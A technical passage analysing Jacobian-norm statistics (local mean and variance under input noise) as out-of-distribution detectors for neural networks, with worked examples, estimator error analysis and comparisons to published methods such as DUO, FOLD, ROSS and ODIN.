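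The formula gives a low norm both when one token has nearly all the probability and when many tokens are equally likely. In the first case, μ is close to that token's row and the other terms have tiny weights. In the second, if n tokens are equally likely and their rows all lie at distance D from μ, the norm is D/√n. For D = 10, that is 5 with four tokens and 0.5 with 400. Liu and colleagues found both effects in Llama-3.1-8B. Across 309 varied prompts, stability had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens. Across 360 prompts with confident predictions, that correlation was 0.08, while stability had a correlation of 0.62 with the gap between the top two logits.

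A stable prediction can also be wrong. On one school mathematics problem, the original prompt gave the right answer with a stability of 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" made the answer wrong and raised the stability to 47. A version without worked examples also gave a wrong answer, with a stability of 49,450, which corresponds to a Jacobian norm of 0.00002. This is only one problem and not an OOD test, but a small Jacobian norm is what we would expect from saturation when a model is confidently wrong.

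Because g² here depends only on the token probabilities and the fixed matrix W, two prompts that lead to the same probabilities get the same score, even if one prompt's hidden state h barely reacts to changes in its embeddings and the other's reacts strongly. To capture this difference, a detector has to multiply by the derivative of h with respect to the embeddings, or measure the transformations between layers as BLOOD does.

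## What the variance under noise adds to the mean

At small noise radii, the local mean is close to g at the input itself. The local variance adds information about how fast g changes nearby. In a smooth network g changes gradually, but the logits of a ReLU network change slope only in jumps, so the two cases need separate mathematical analyses.

### Smooth functions

Suppose that g is smooth around x, as it is for a network with smooth activation functions wherever g isn't zero. For small noise u,

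g(x + u) ≈ g(x) + ∇g·u + ½ uᵀHu

where ∇g and H hold the first and second derivatives of g with respect to the inputs. The coordinates of cube noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance ε²/3. The linear term therefore averages to zero, and only the diagonal entries of H contribute to the average of the quadratic term. Their sum is the Laplacian Δg, which gives

M(x) ≈ g(x) + (ε²/6) Δg(x)

The leading part of the variance comes from the linear term:

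V(x) ≈ E[(∇g·u)²] = (ε²/3) ‖∇g(x)‖²

For noise from a ball of radius ε, each coordinate has variance ε²/(d + 2). This value replaces ε²/3 in the second formula, and half of it replaces ε²/6 in the first.

The function f(x) = x³/3, for which g(x) = x², shows how accurate the formulas are. At x = 2, the first derivative of g is 4 and the second is 2, so with ε = 0.3 the formulas give a local mean of 4.03 and a local variance of 0.48. The exact values are 4.03 and 0.4807. At x = 0, where g has its minimum, the formula gives a variance of zero, while the exact value is 0.0007. At a peak or trough of g, the variance shrinks with the fourth power of the noise radius instead of the square.

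The gradient of g depends on the second derivatives of f:

∂g/∂xₖ = (1/g) Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ ∂²fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ

Each second derivative is multiplied by the corresponding slope, and the sum is divided by g. A steep output can therefore reduce how much another output's curvature adds to the local variance. For example, if f₁ = 10x₁ and f₂ = x₂²/2, then g = √(100 + x₂²). At x₂ = 1, the local variance is 1/101 of what it would be for f₂ alone, although f₂ has the same curvature in both cases.

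The two approximations hold only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which g changes. A bound known as the Poincaré inequality holds for any noise radius:

V(x) ≤ (4ε²/π²) E‖∇g(x + u)‖²

The average on the right runs over the whole cube, so the gradient at x alone is not enough to compute it. If the gradient is constant, the bound is only 22% above the first-order formula. The bound requires that g has no jumps, but kinks are allowed. It is enough for g to be Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes faster than some fixed rate.

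### The spread relative to the mean

For saturated softmax outputs, both statistics can be tiny, but their ratio still carries information. In the two-class example with p = σ(w·x), the softmax Jacobian norm is √2 ‖w‖ p(1 − p). Differentiating it gives ‖∇g‖ = g ‖w‖ |1 − 2p|, so for small noise

√V / M ≈ (ε/√3) ‖w‖ |1 − 2p|

For a confident prediction, |1 − 2p| is close to 1. Saturation shrinks the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor, so their ratio measures the slope of the logit gap, ‖w‖.

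We can see why this could be useful from the earlier pair of inputs whose ranking reversed when the last layer's weights and biases doubled. The table assumes a noise radius of 0.1 and slopes spread over many pixels. The small-noise formula is inaccurate for the steepest slopes, so the ratios come from treating the noise in the logit gap as Gaussian.

| Input | Logit gap | Slope of the gap | g, softmax outputs | √V / M |
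|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 6 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.6 |
| OOD | 4 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| ID, last layer doubled | 12 | 20 | 0.00017 | 1.7 |
| OOD, last layer doubled | 8 | 2 | 0.00095 | 0.12 |

Doubling the last layer reverses the order of the norms but not of the ratios. The ratio doesn't establish whether ID or OOD inputs have steeper logit gaps. ODIN's measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that ID inputs do, so a low ratio would indicate an OOD input. An ID input on the decision boundary would then be wrongly flagged as OOD, because |1 − 2p| is zero there regardless of the slope. With more than two classes, the formula holds only approximately, and only when one rival class has most of the remaining probability.

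### Jumps between linear regions

For the logits of a ReLU network, g is constant inside each linear region. Its gradient and Laplacian are zero at almost every point, so the two approximations would give M = g and V = 0 for nearly every input. The Poincaré bound would also give zero, but it doesn't apply because g jumps at the borders. All of the local variance comes from noisy copies that land in different regions. If a copy lands in region r with probability πᵣ, and the norm there is gᵣ, then

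M = Σᵣ πᵣ gᵣ and V = Σᵣ πᵣ (gᵣ − M)²

Suppose 90% of the copies stay in a region with norm 2 and 10% land in one with norm 6. The local mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, and the local variance is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44. The 10% of copies that cross the border contribute 90% of the variance.

Small samples can miss such crossings. With 10 copies, there is a 35% chance that none crosses the border, and the sample variance is then exactly zero. With 50 copies, the chance is 0.5%. But if only 1% of copies cross, there is still a 61% chance that none of the 50 reaches the second region.

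Whether a noisy copy of an image crosses a border depends on how far the noise moves it perpendicular to the border. Cube noise with a radius of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058 in any single direction. If an image is 0.1 away from a border that involves many pixels, about 4% of its noisy copies cross it. Noise from a ball of radius 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.0036 in each direction, so the copies would practically never cross.

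The variance also grows with the noise radius at a different rate than in a smooth network. Consider borders along a line, far enough apart that a copy reaches at most one of them, and let g jump by D at each. An input at distance t from a border sends a share q = (ε − t)/(2ε) of its copies across, which gives a local variance of q(1 − q)D². If there are ρ borders per unit of length, averaging over all positions of the input gives

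average V = ρD²ε/3

Halving the noise radius halves this average, whereas in a smooth network it would quarter the variance. For an input exactly on a border, the variance is D²/4 at any radius too small to reach another border.

In the formula, the variance depends on the size of the jumps at the borders as well as the number of borders. Three times as many borders with jumps a third as large give a third of the variance. Novak and colleagues found a low count of switching units near training images, but this doesn't establish that the local variance is lower there. The norm also rose sharply away from those images, so the variance could be highest at the edge of the region around them and lower again further out. Some unusual ID images may lie on that edge.

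The local variance also misses any change in the Jacobian's direction that leaves its norm the same, as happened with the softmax outputs in the earlier worked example.

*FRInGe* (2026) uses a measure with the opposite limitation. It tests attribution maps, which give each input value a share of the credit for a prediction. The test makes ten copies of an input, adds uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02 to every value, and records the largest change in the map relative to the length of the noise. Because it scales each map to length 1 before comparing them, it detects changes in the map's pattern but not in its overall size. The test is a precedent for cube noise, but it is meant to check explanations, not to detect OOD inputs.

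### Random probes and their false variance

Even when the norm at every copy is exact, a finite sample leaves some error in the estimated mean and variance. If the norms have a normal distribution, the sample variance from 50 copies has a standard error of 20% of the true value. In the example with norms 2 and 6, this rises to 38% because the variance depends heavily on a few copies. The sample mean in that example is more reliable, with a standard error of 7%.

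Estimating the norm with random probes, as BLOOD does with (wᵀJv)², adds another error. It is largest for a Jacobian of rank one, which responds to a single input direction. Write this Jacobian as J = c abᵀ, where a and b are unit vectors. With Gaussian probes,

(wᵀJv)² = c² (w·a)² (b·v)²

The two squared factors are independent, and each has mean 1 and mean square 3. Their product has mean 1 and variance 3 × 3 − 1 = 8, so an average over 50 pairs has a relative error of √(8/50) = 40%. Using ‖Jv‖² instead removes the factor (w·a)², which reduces the variance to 2 and the relative error with 50 probes to √(2/50) = 20%.

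Dropping w requires no extra computation, because *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* computes Jv with forward-mode automatic differentiation, which produces the whole vector in a single pass. Multiplying that vector by w only discards information. The Jacobian's norm is easier to estimate when the Jacobian responds equally to several directions. With nine such directions, an estimate from 50 probes of ‖Jv‖² has a relative error of about 7%.

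These errors are in g². Taking the square root roughly halves them, so in the rank-one case the estimate of g is off by about 10% or 20%. If g is exactly 3 throughout the neighbourhood, the true local variance is zero. But with fresh probes at each copy, the estimates of g still vary, with a sample variance of about 0.09 for ‖Jv‖² and 0.36 for (wᵀJv)².

This false variance is proportional to g², so an input with twice the Jacobian norm has four times as much of it, even if the norm doesn't vary around either input. A detector built on the contaminated variance could therefore separate ID from OOD inputs quite well while measuring only the mean. Anyone who reports a good AUROC for the local variance has to rule this out.

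*A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) estimates the squared Jacobian norm from the effect of random noise on the output, and concludes that the estimator is usable because its variance is bounded. The probe error is harmless there because the penalty averages over many training examples and individual errors largely cancel. A bounded error can still be too large for a statistic that describes the variation around a single input.

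An exact calculation avoids the problem and often takes less computation. The table counts passes of automatic differentiation for 50 noisy copies, with 50 probes at each copy in the last two rows. The last column is for a rank-one Jacobian.

| Method | Passes, 10 classes | Passes, 1,000 classes | False variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Jacobian | 500 | 50,000 | 0 |
| ‖Jv‖² | 2,500 | 2,500 | about 1% of g² |
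| (wᵀJv)² | 2,500 | 2,500 | about 4% of g² |

The exact method needs a fifth as many passes as the probes for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but twenty times as many for an ImageNet classifier. The softmax baseline needs only one forward pass, so the two statistics have to improve detection considerably to justify the extra computation. Processing the copies in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

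When an exact calculation takes too much compute, splitting the probes can remove the false variance. Each noisy copy gets two estimates of g, one from each half of its probes. The errors of the two estimates are independent, so the covariance between the estimates across copies reflects only the variation they share, which is the local variance apart from a small bias due to the square root. In the example with g = 3 and a true variance of zero, 50 copies with 25 probes of ‖Jv‖² in each half give a covariance that averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so a true local variance of 0.01 would still be undetectable at this sample size.

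Another option is to use the same probes for every copy. If the Jacobian doesn't change between copies, the estimates are identical and the false variance disappears. But if the Jacobian turns without changing its norm, its response to the fixed probes changes, and a false variance reappears.

Checking one estimator against another also helps. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* computes the squared norm both from small finite steps and by automatic differentiation, and the effect had the same direction under both methods in every task. Finite-step estimates can differ from derivatives in a ReLU network because a step that crosses a border between linear regions averages the slopes on both sides.

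### Choosing the noise radius

The noise radius must be large enough for the variation in g to exceed the estimation error and, in a ReLU network, for some copies to reach other linear regions. If it is too large, the copies are barely related to the original input.

Very large noise removes all information about the input. Suppose the Jacobian is that of a ReLU network's logits, and each noisy copy of an input x is x + εs, where s is uniform in the cube from −1 to 1. As ε grows, x becomes negligible beside εs, and the linear region containing the copy depends only on the direction of s. The local mean and variance therefore each approach a value that is the same for every input, and the AUROC of both approaches 50%.

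Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, prove a related result for Gaussian noise added to the activations of every hidden layer. They split the last hidden representation into a part that grows in proportion to the noise level σ and doesn't depend on the input, and an input-dependent part that stays below a bound that doesn't grow with σ. With enough noise, the first part determines the prediction, so the distribution of predicted classes depends only on the network. The proof assumes only that the inputs have limited length.

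Their experiments with small noise suggest an upper limit for the radius, since a radius that flips the labels of many ID images is probably too large. They define an image's escape noise as the lowest noise level at which the network keeps its original prediction in at most half of the runs. In one CIFAR-10 example, a typical picture of a horse kept its label at σ = 0.2, while the label of an unusual horse had begun to shift towards "bird" or "airplane". Escape noise was also larger for images that other measures rate as regular than for images that networks tend to memorise.

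These levels don't carry over to pixel noise, because APEX adds noise at every layer. Ren and colleagues also trained networks with increasing shares of random labels and found that the average escape noise fell steadily when they perturbed the activations, but followed no consistent trend when they perturbed the inputs. To first order, input noise can move a hidden representation only in directions that the Jacobian of the earlier layers produces. For the regularity of individual images, however, the two kinds of noise gave similar trends. All of these tests used data from the training distribution or altered labels, so they don't show which kind of noise is better for OOD detection.

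One can choose a radius within the acceptable range without OOD examples. *DUO* selects the layer it measures by testing how well each layer's sensitivity separates ID images from rotated or flipped copies, and the same test could select a noise radius. But rotated images are only a rough substitute for OOD data, because near-OOD images often differ from ID images in the objects they show rather than in how those objects are positioned. The test can fail outright for handwritten digits, since some, such as 0, look much the same upside down.

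Computing the variance at two radii provides another check. In a smooth network, doubling a small radius should roughly quadruple the variance. If the variance hardly changes, either the input lies close to a border or the estimate is mostly probe error.

### Curvature in the weights and in the features

No known published study computes both the local mean and the local variance of g over a uniform neighbourhood and reports how well they detect OOD inputs. The available evidence comes from methods that differentiate another quantity or summarise the noisy copies differently.

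*USAD* (2026) uses a similar procedure but measures a different quantity. To detect adversarial examples, it adds Gaussian noise to an input K times and computes the covariance matrix of the network's features across the noisy copies. By the noise amplification formula, the sum of this matrix's diagonal entries is proportional to g² of the features for small noise, so it reflects the size of the Jacobian norm, not its variation across the copies. The method also tests whether two sets of inputs have different distributions of covariance matrices, which is easier than classifying a single input.

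*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* studies second derivatives, but of the loss with respect to the network's weights. These derivatives form the loss Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The paper estimates this eigenvalue for the average loss over a whole dataset, and the table gives its mean across the datasets in each group.

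| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 202.8 | 1,228.1 | 3,417.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 316.9 | 681.7 | 2,347.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 548.7 | 941.6 | 1,147.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 702.4 | 1,170.5 | 1,971.9 |

For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD value is 6.1 times the ID value, and the far-OOD value is 16.9 times the ID value. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the factors are only 1.7 and 2.8. The average curvature, measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, also rises from ID to near-OOD data in all four cases, but on CIFAR-100 it is nearly the same for near-OOD and far-OOD data (about 25,400 and 26,000). For individual images, the OOD values were higher and more widely spread than the ID values. This spread is between different images, whereas the local variance measures variation around a single image.

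The direction of the effect agrees with the smoothness view, but part of the effect may come from confidence. The loss Hessian contains the term J_θᵀ A J_θ, where J_θ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights and A = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the softmax matrix defined earlier. When the network is confident, A is close to zero, and so is this term. ID images usually get more confident predictions, so they would have lower curvature even if J_θ were equally large for all images. The paper cites evidence that the Hessian with respect to the logits closely tracks the spectrum of the full Hessian.

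The paper's detector, FOLD, avoids the expensive calculation over all weights. It starts from the energy function log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) and takes second derivatives with respect to the features that enter the last layer. If wᵢ is the weight vector of class i and μ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, the chain rule gives the sum of the diagonal entries as

Σᵢ pᵢ ‖wᵢ − μ‖²

This is almost the formula for the squared softmax Jacobian norm at the last layer, with pᵢ in place of pᵢ². With two classes it reduces to p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖², which ranks inputs exactly as the softmax baseline does. FOLD also partially normalises the features first, so their length affects the result. It sets the strength of the normalisation using artificial OOD samples, which it creates by masking logits of ID data.

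FOLD improved the average AUROC by 1.63% and reduced FPR95 by 2.30% compared with earlier methods, using about as much compute as an ordinary forward pass. These results are good evidence for the score as a detector, but we can infer little from them about the local variance of g, because the score uses neither noise nor a derivative with respect to the input.

### Noise-averaged sensitivity in diffusion models

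DUO does differentiate with respect to the input, but it uses a denoiser rather than a classifier. A denoiser is the part of a diffusion model that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. DUO adds noise to the test image and passes it through a denoiser trained on ID images. It then moves the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along each of 32 random directions and measures how an intermediate layer responds. From these responses it estimates the three strongest response patterns and adds up their squared strengths. It repeats this at three noise levels and takes a weighted average of the sums.

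The result is an average of the dominant part of that layer's squared Jacobian norm, so it resembles the local mean. DUO doesn't use the variance of this quantity across noise draws. Its final score combines the sensitivity with the reconstruction error (the difference between the original and denoised images), and a high score means "more OOD".

The theoretical case for using sensitivity starts from an identity for an ideal denoiser, which returns the average of all clean images compatible with the noisy one. The denoiser's Jacobian is proportional to the covariance matrix of those clean images, so high sensitivity means that very different clean images could have produced the same noisy input.

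DUO's main theorem applies this to a simple arrangement of the data. Half of the ID data lie on each of two parallel flat sheets, with a Gaussian distribution along each sheet. The OOD data lie on the plane halfway between the sheets and vary along it in the same way. The covariance score is then higher on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs at every noise level between the two extremes. If the score uses only the K largest eigenvalues, the theorem also requires the K-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance within a sheet to be less than a quarter of the squared distance between the sheets.

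Reducing the sheets to single points makes the mechanism easy to compute and shows how the local variance would behave. If the ID data are the numbers −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the ideal denoiser is D(x) = tanh(x), and its Jacobian norm is g(x) = 1 − tanh²(x). The table leaves out DUO's averaging over noise and uses cube noise with a radius of 0.1 for the local variance.

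| Input | x | g | Rate of change of g | Local variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, halfway between the ID points | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.000009 |
| OOD, closer to one ID point | 0.5 | 0.79 | −0.73 | 0.0018 |
| ID | 1 | 0.42 | −0.64 | 0.0014 |
| OOD, outside both ID points | 3 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.000001 |

At the halfway point, the denoiser can't determine which ID value the input came from, so its output changes quickly with the input. This is the OOD case that the theorem covers, and g is higher there than at the ID point. But the local variance is about 150 times lower, because g peaks at the halfway point and is nearly flat around it. An OOD input can therefore have a higher local mean than an ID input but a lower local variance.

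The other two rows show that the results depend heavily on where the OOD data lie. At x = 3, outside both ID points, g is far lower than at the ID point, which is the reverse of the theorem's conclusion. The local variance is higher than at the ID point at x = 0.5 but lower at the other two OOD points, so no fixed rule for the variance works for all three. *DUO* acknowledges that the order of ID and OOD scores depends on assumptions about both distributions.

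The theorem also concerns the denoiser's output, whereas the detector measures an intermediate layer. In tests with house numbers as OOD data, intermediate layers were more sensitive on the house numbers than on ID images, while the output was about equally sensitive on both or less sensitive on the house numbers. Both measurements come from the same network and the same images, so the choice of layer alone can erase or reverse the signal.

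On twelve combinations of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and photographs of celebrities (CelebA), DUO had an average AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 83.8% for EigenScore, the best earlier method. DUO's AUROC was 98.6% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but only 65.7% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 54.4% for CIFAR-100 against CelebA. These figures are for the combined score, so they can't be attributed to sensitivity alone.

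Averaging over noise made little difference in these experiments. The standard version draws the noise once at each noise level. The average AUROC stayed between 89.2% and 90.1% as the number of draws and other settings, such as the number of directions, changed. The paper concludes that most of the variation in sensitivity comes from differences between clean images, not from the noise draw. If the same were true of classifiers, using many noisy copies would barely improve the local mean, so the extra computation would be worthwhile only if the variance helped.

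The single draw also reduces computation. DUO evaluates the network 197 times per image, including 192 evaluations for the two steps along each of 32 directions at three noise levels. On one A100 graphics processor, this took 0.28 seconds, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore. DUO uses only low and intermediate noise levels because the theoretical difference in the covariance score between ID and OOD inputs tends to zero at very high levels.

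### Jacobian stability along a flow

*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a measure of how the Jacobian itself changes, which makes it more similar to the local variance. In these flow models, a network gives the velocity at each point on a sample's path between noise and data. The Jacobian contains the derivatives of this velocity with respect to the sample's current position.

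The measure applies the Jacobians at two successive steps to the same random direction, computes the cosine similarity of the two responses, and averages it over several directions. The average is near 1 if the two responses point in nearly the same direction. The hypothesis is that it stays near 1 for ID samples and drops sharply for OOD samples. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the responses, so a Jacobian that doubles between two steps still gives a value of 1, even though its norm has doubled. The measure also compares points along the sample's own path rather than in a random neighbourhood.

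The evidence for this hypothesis is a plot of one vowel in the word "cat", showing a correct pronunciation, a wrong one and noise. The paper gives no detection rate for the measure, but it does report AUROCs for simpler measures used to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children reading aloud. A likelihood score that uses the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries reached 66.8% when compared with the same model's result without the text. A score for the straightness of the path, which needs no Jacobian, reached 73.8%, and a method based on speech recognition reached 91.5%.

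## Inputs that the statistics fail to separate

Even with exact Jacobians and a sensible noise radius, some OOD inputs have the same local mean and variance as ID inputs. For certain networks and input changes, a short proof shows that no threshold can separate the two. On photographs, the usual problem is that ID and OOD values overlap, and which group has higher values can vary between networks.

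### Networks and directions without a signal

The logits of an affine network have the same Jacobian everywhere, so every input has the same local mean and a local variance of zero. All inputs get the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 50%. The Jacobian norm of the softmax outputs varies, but only with the class probabilities.

A more flexible network can still have directions that carry no signal. Write it as f(x) = h(Px), where P is the weight matrix of the first layer and h is everything after it. If a shift n satisfies Pn = 0, then for every noise vector u

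f(x + n + u) = h(Px + Pu) = f(x + u)

The Jacobians at x + n + u and x + u are also equal, because each is the Jacobian of h at the same point, multiplied by P. Shifting the image by n therefore leaves both statistics unchanged at any noise radius. With 100 units and 784 pixels, P has at most 100 independent rows, so these shifts form a space of at least 684 dimensions.

Such shifts can be large. For a picture x of a digit and a picture y of a shoe, we can add to x the part of y − x that P maps to zero. If y − x were spread evenly over all directions, this part would account for 87% of the squared distance between x and y. The real share depends on the trained weights, and the shifted image may have pixel values outside the valid range. No score that uses only this network's layers or outputs can distinguish the shifted image from x, because every layer has the same values for both.

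The proof applies only when the information is lost in a linear first layer. A convolutional layer that applies 64 filters to patches of 27 pixel values may not lose any. If a later layer maps two images to the same features, the layers before it may still respond differently to noise around each image, so the network's Jacobians at the two images can differ.

### Far along a ray

When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it ends up in a single linear region of a ReLU network, as Hein and colleagues used in their proof about confidence. The noisy copies of αx end up there too. Suppose that one border of the region is a·z + b = 0 and the region lies on its positive side. All of the cube noise with radius ε stays on that side once

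α(a·x) + b > ε‖a‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a. If a·x is positive for every border, some finite α satisfies all of these conditions. From then on, the local variance of the logit Jacobian norm is exactly zero. The only exceptions are rays parallel to a border, which make up a negligible share of all directions.

The table applies this to the three-unit network worked out by hand earlier, with a noise radius of 0.1. "Far out" means the limit as α grows large.

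| Direction of the ray | Local mean far out, logits | Local variance far out, logits | Top softmax probability far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| (−1, 1) | 4.47 | 0 | 100% |
| (1, −1) | 2.24 | 0 | 100% |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (1, 0), along a border | 2.62 | 0.15 | 100% |

Some OOD inputs have low local variance and a local mean that can take almost any value, including one within the range of ID inputs. A detector that flags high local variance accepts nearly all of these inputs, and one that flags low variance catches them only if ID inputs have clearly positive variance, which they may not where borders are sparse around the data.

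In the direction (−1, −1), all three units are off and both rows of the Jacobian are zero. The theorem of Hein and colleagues requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows, so it doesn't apply here, and the confidence stays at 50%. In other directions, the confidence tends to 100%. Hein and colleagues conclude that methods which only process the classifier's outputs can't detect these high-confidence inputs. Raising the softmax temperature doesn't help, and ODIN's first step moves the input towards even higher confidence.

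Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their logits are sums of terms that approach zero with distance from the training points, and Hein and colleagues prove that these networks give nearly uniform probabilities far from those points. The Jacobian of the logits also approaches zero, so a low local mean of its norm would identify far inputs.

Hein and colleagues' training method for ReLU networks, ACET, adds noise images to the training data, searches near each one for the most confident prediction, and penalises that confidence. On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, so the failure still occurred, but further out. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the classifier and proves that this class outweighs the original ones far from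 the data. The ReLU part of that network still becomes affine along the ray, so that part's Jacobian remains constant there.

These proofs rule out a universal guarantee. How often realistic OOD inputs cause the same trouble is a separate question, and it needs measurements.

### Ambiguous ID images

An ID image near a class boundary can have a high softmax Jacobian norm because the network gives similar probabilities to more than one class. If OOD images also lie near boundaries, a threshold on the norm can't separate an ambiguous image of a cat from an image of an animal outside the training classes. No known study reports an AUROC for ambiguous ID images alone, but results from one recent method on three networks provide indirect evidence.

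*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces a detector called ROSS. It adds Gaussian noise to 25 copies of an image and computes an existing OOD score S for each copy. It then takes the median of these scores and their median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. For small noise u with standard deviation σ, S(x + u) ≈ S(x) + ∇S·u, so the deviation is about 0.67σ‖∇S‖. The deviation therefore measures how steep the score is around the image, which is related to the local mean of the Jacobian norm rather than to its local variance.

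The table gives the AUROC in percent when this spread is the only score and a larger spread counts as more OOD. S is a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities. The near-OOD and far-OOD values are averages over the datasets in each group.

| Training data | Accuracy on ID images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 73.0 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.2 | 48.7 | 31.6 |

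For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images tend to have less stable scores than in-distribution images, as the smoothness view predicts, but for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 they tend to have more stable scores. A detector that flags less stable scores as OOD because that works on CIFAR-10 would do worse than chance on CIFAR-100.

Ambiguity could explain the reversal. The CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 22.75% of its own test images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must accept at least 78% of the misclassified ones. If those images are the most sensitive, the threshold must be very permissive. But the networks also differ in their number of classes, and the noise may have been too strong for the harder tasks. Strong noise can lower the probability of a confident prediction further than that of an uncertain one. Stoica and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ID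 and OOD images can be equally unstable in large models, but an AUROC near 32% means the OOD images were usually more stable.

### Brightness, contrast and texture

Two image datasets may also differ in ways that have little to do with what the network learned. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* includes scores computed from the pixels alone. One measures how far an image's average colour is from the training average, and another does the same for the spread of its pixel values. The table gives their AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

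| OOD images | Average colour | Spread of pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| House numbers | 60.5 | 86.0 |
| MNIST digits | 98.6 | 36.2 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 71.9 | 58.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 52.9 | 52.0 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 49.3 | 42.9 |

Average colour alone separates digits from CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly, because the digits are mostly black. A Jacobian score that only followed brightness would therefore do very well in that test, but it would be no use on Tiny ImageNet, where both pixel scores are close to chance. On Gaussian noise both scores are far below 50%, because the noise has a more typical average and spread than most real CIFAR-10 images. Tests of the local mean or variance should therefore also report these pixel scores.

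Including deeper layers doesn't remove the problem. The same paper compares an image's activations with the training averages stored in the batch normalisation layers. The deviation summed over all layers had an AUROC of 100% on Gaussian noise but only 34.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 22.7% on scenes. Photographs from other datasets often matched the stored averages better than CIFAR-10's own test images did.

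Texture also affects sensitivity to noise. On CIFAR-10, the spread that Stoica and colleagues measured reached 78.2% on house numbers but 61.1% on textures. On ImageNet it reached only 27.9% on textures. They suspect that some images plainly unlike the training data have stable scores because the network is insensitive to them. This explanation fits the view that networks respond more strongly to familiar inputs, but it contradicts the rule that high instability means an input is out-of-distribution.

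Zhang and colleagues exclude resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN from their benchmark because visible artefacts make detection trivial. ODIN's original tests included such images, so its large improvements partly reflect an easier task.

### Near-OOD images

Near-OOD images combine familiar edges, textures and parts in ways that match no known class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of small photographs, so they differ little in style and image quality.

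In the MNIST network of Hein and colleagues, softmax confidence separated digits from handwritten letters less well (AUROC 88.3%) than from clothing (97.2%) or grey photographs (99.6%). Their ACET training, which teaches a network to be unsure about noise, raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC against house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%. It didn't help with the unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-100, where the AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.2%.

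The internal representations also overlap. *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* reports that in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the middle half of the test images had feature lengths between 5.78 and 6.97, compared with 5.46 to 6.63 for Tiny ImageNet. OOD images have shorter features on average, but no length threshold separates the two groups well.

Measures closer to the Jacobian have the same difficulty. The curvature in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* is lower for near-OOD than for far-OOD data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* reports only about 62% for unseen newsgroups. The ROSS spread scores 48.5% and 49.0% on the two ImageNet near-OOD datasets, which is no better than chance.

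It is also hard to decide which images should count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues include a "full-spectrum" test, in which blurred, restyled or newly collected photographs of known classes count as ID. A good system should still classify a blurred photograph of a dog. But blur can change a Jacobian norm considerably, so a detector that does well on ordinary tests may reject these images. This test was hard for all the methods in the benchmark.

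### Comparison with standard detectors

The published results of OpenOOD v1.5 cover about 40 methods, none of which scores an image by the norm of its input-output Jacobian. The closest are ODIN and GradNorm. The table gives AUROC in percent from Zhang and colleagues, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all training images. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training features.

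| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 | 57.55 | 72.96 | 90.25 |

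ODIN does worse than the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, the dataset where its larger input gradients were first reported. GradNorm does well on far-OOD images for ImageNet but is close to chance on CIFAR-10. The performance of standard scores also varies between datasets, though less. The nearest-neighbour score is the best in this table on CIFAR-10 but falls below the softmax baseline on near-OOD images for ImageNet.

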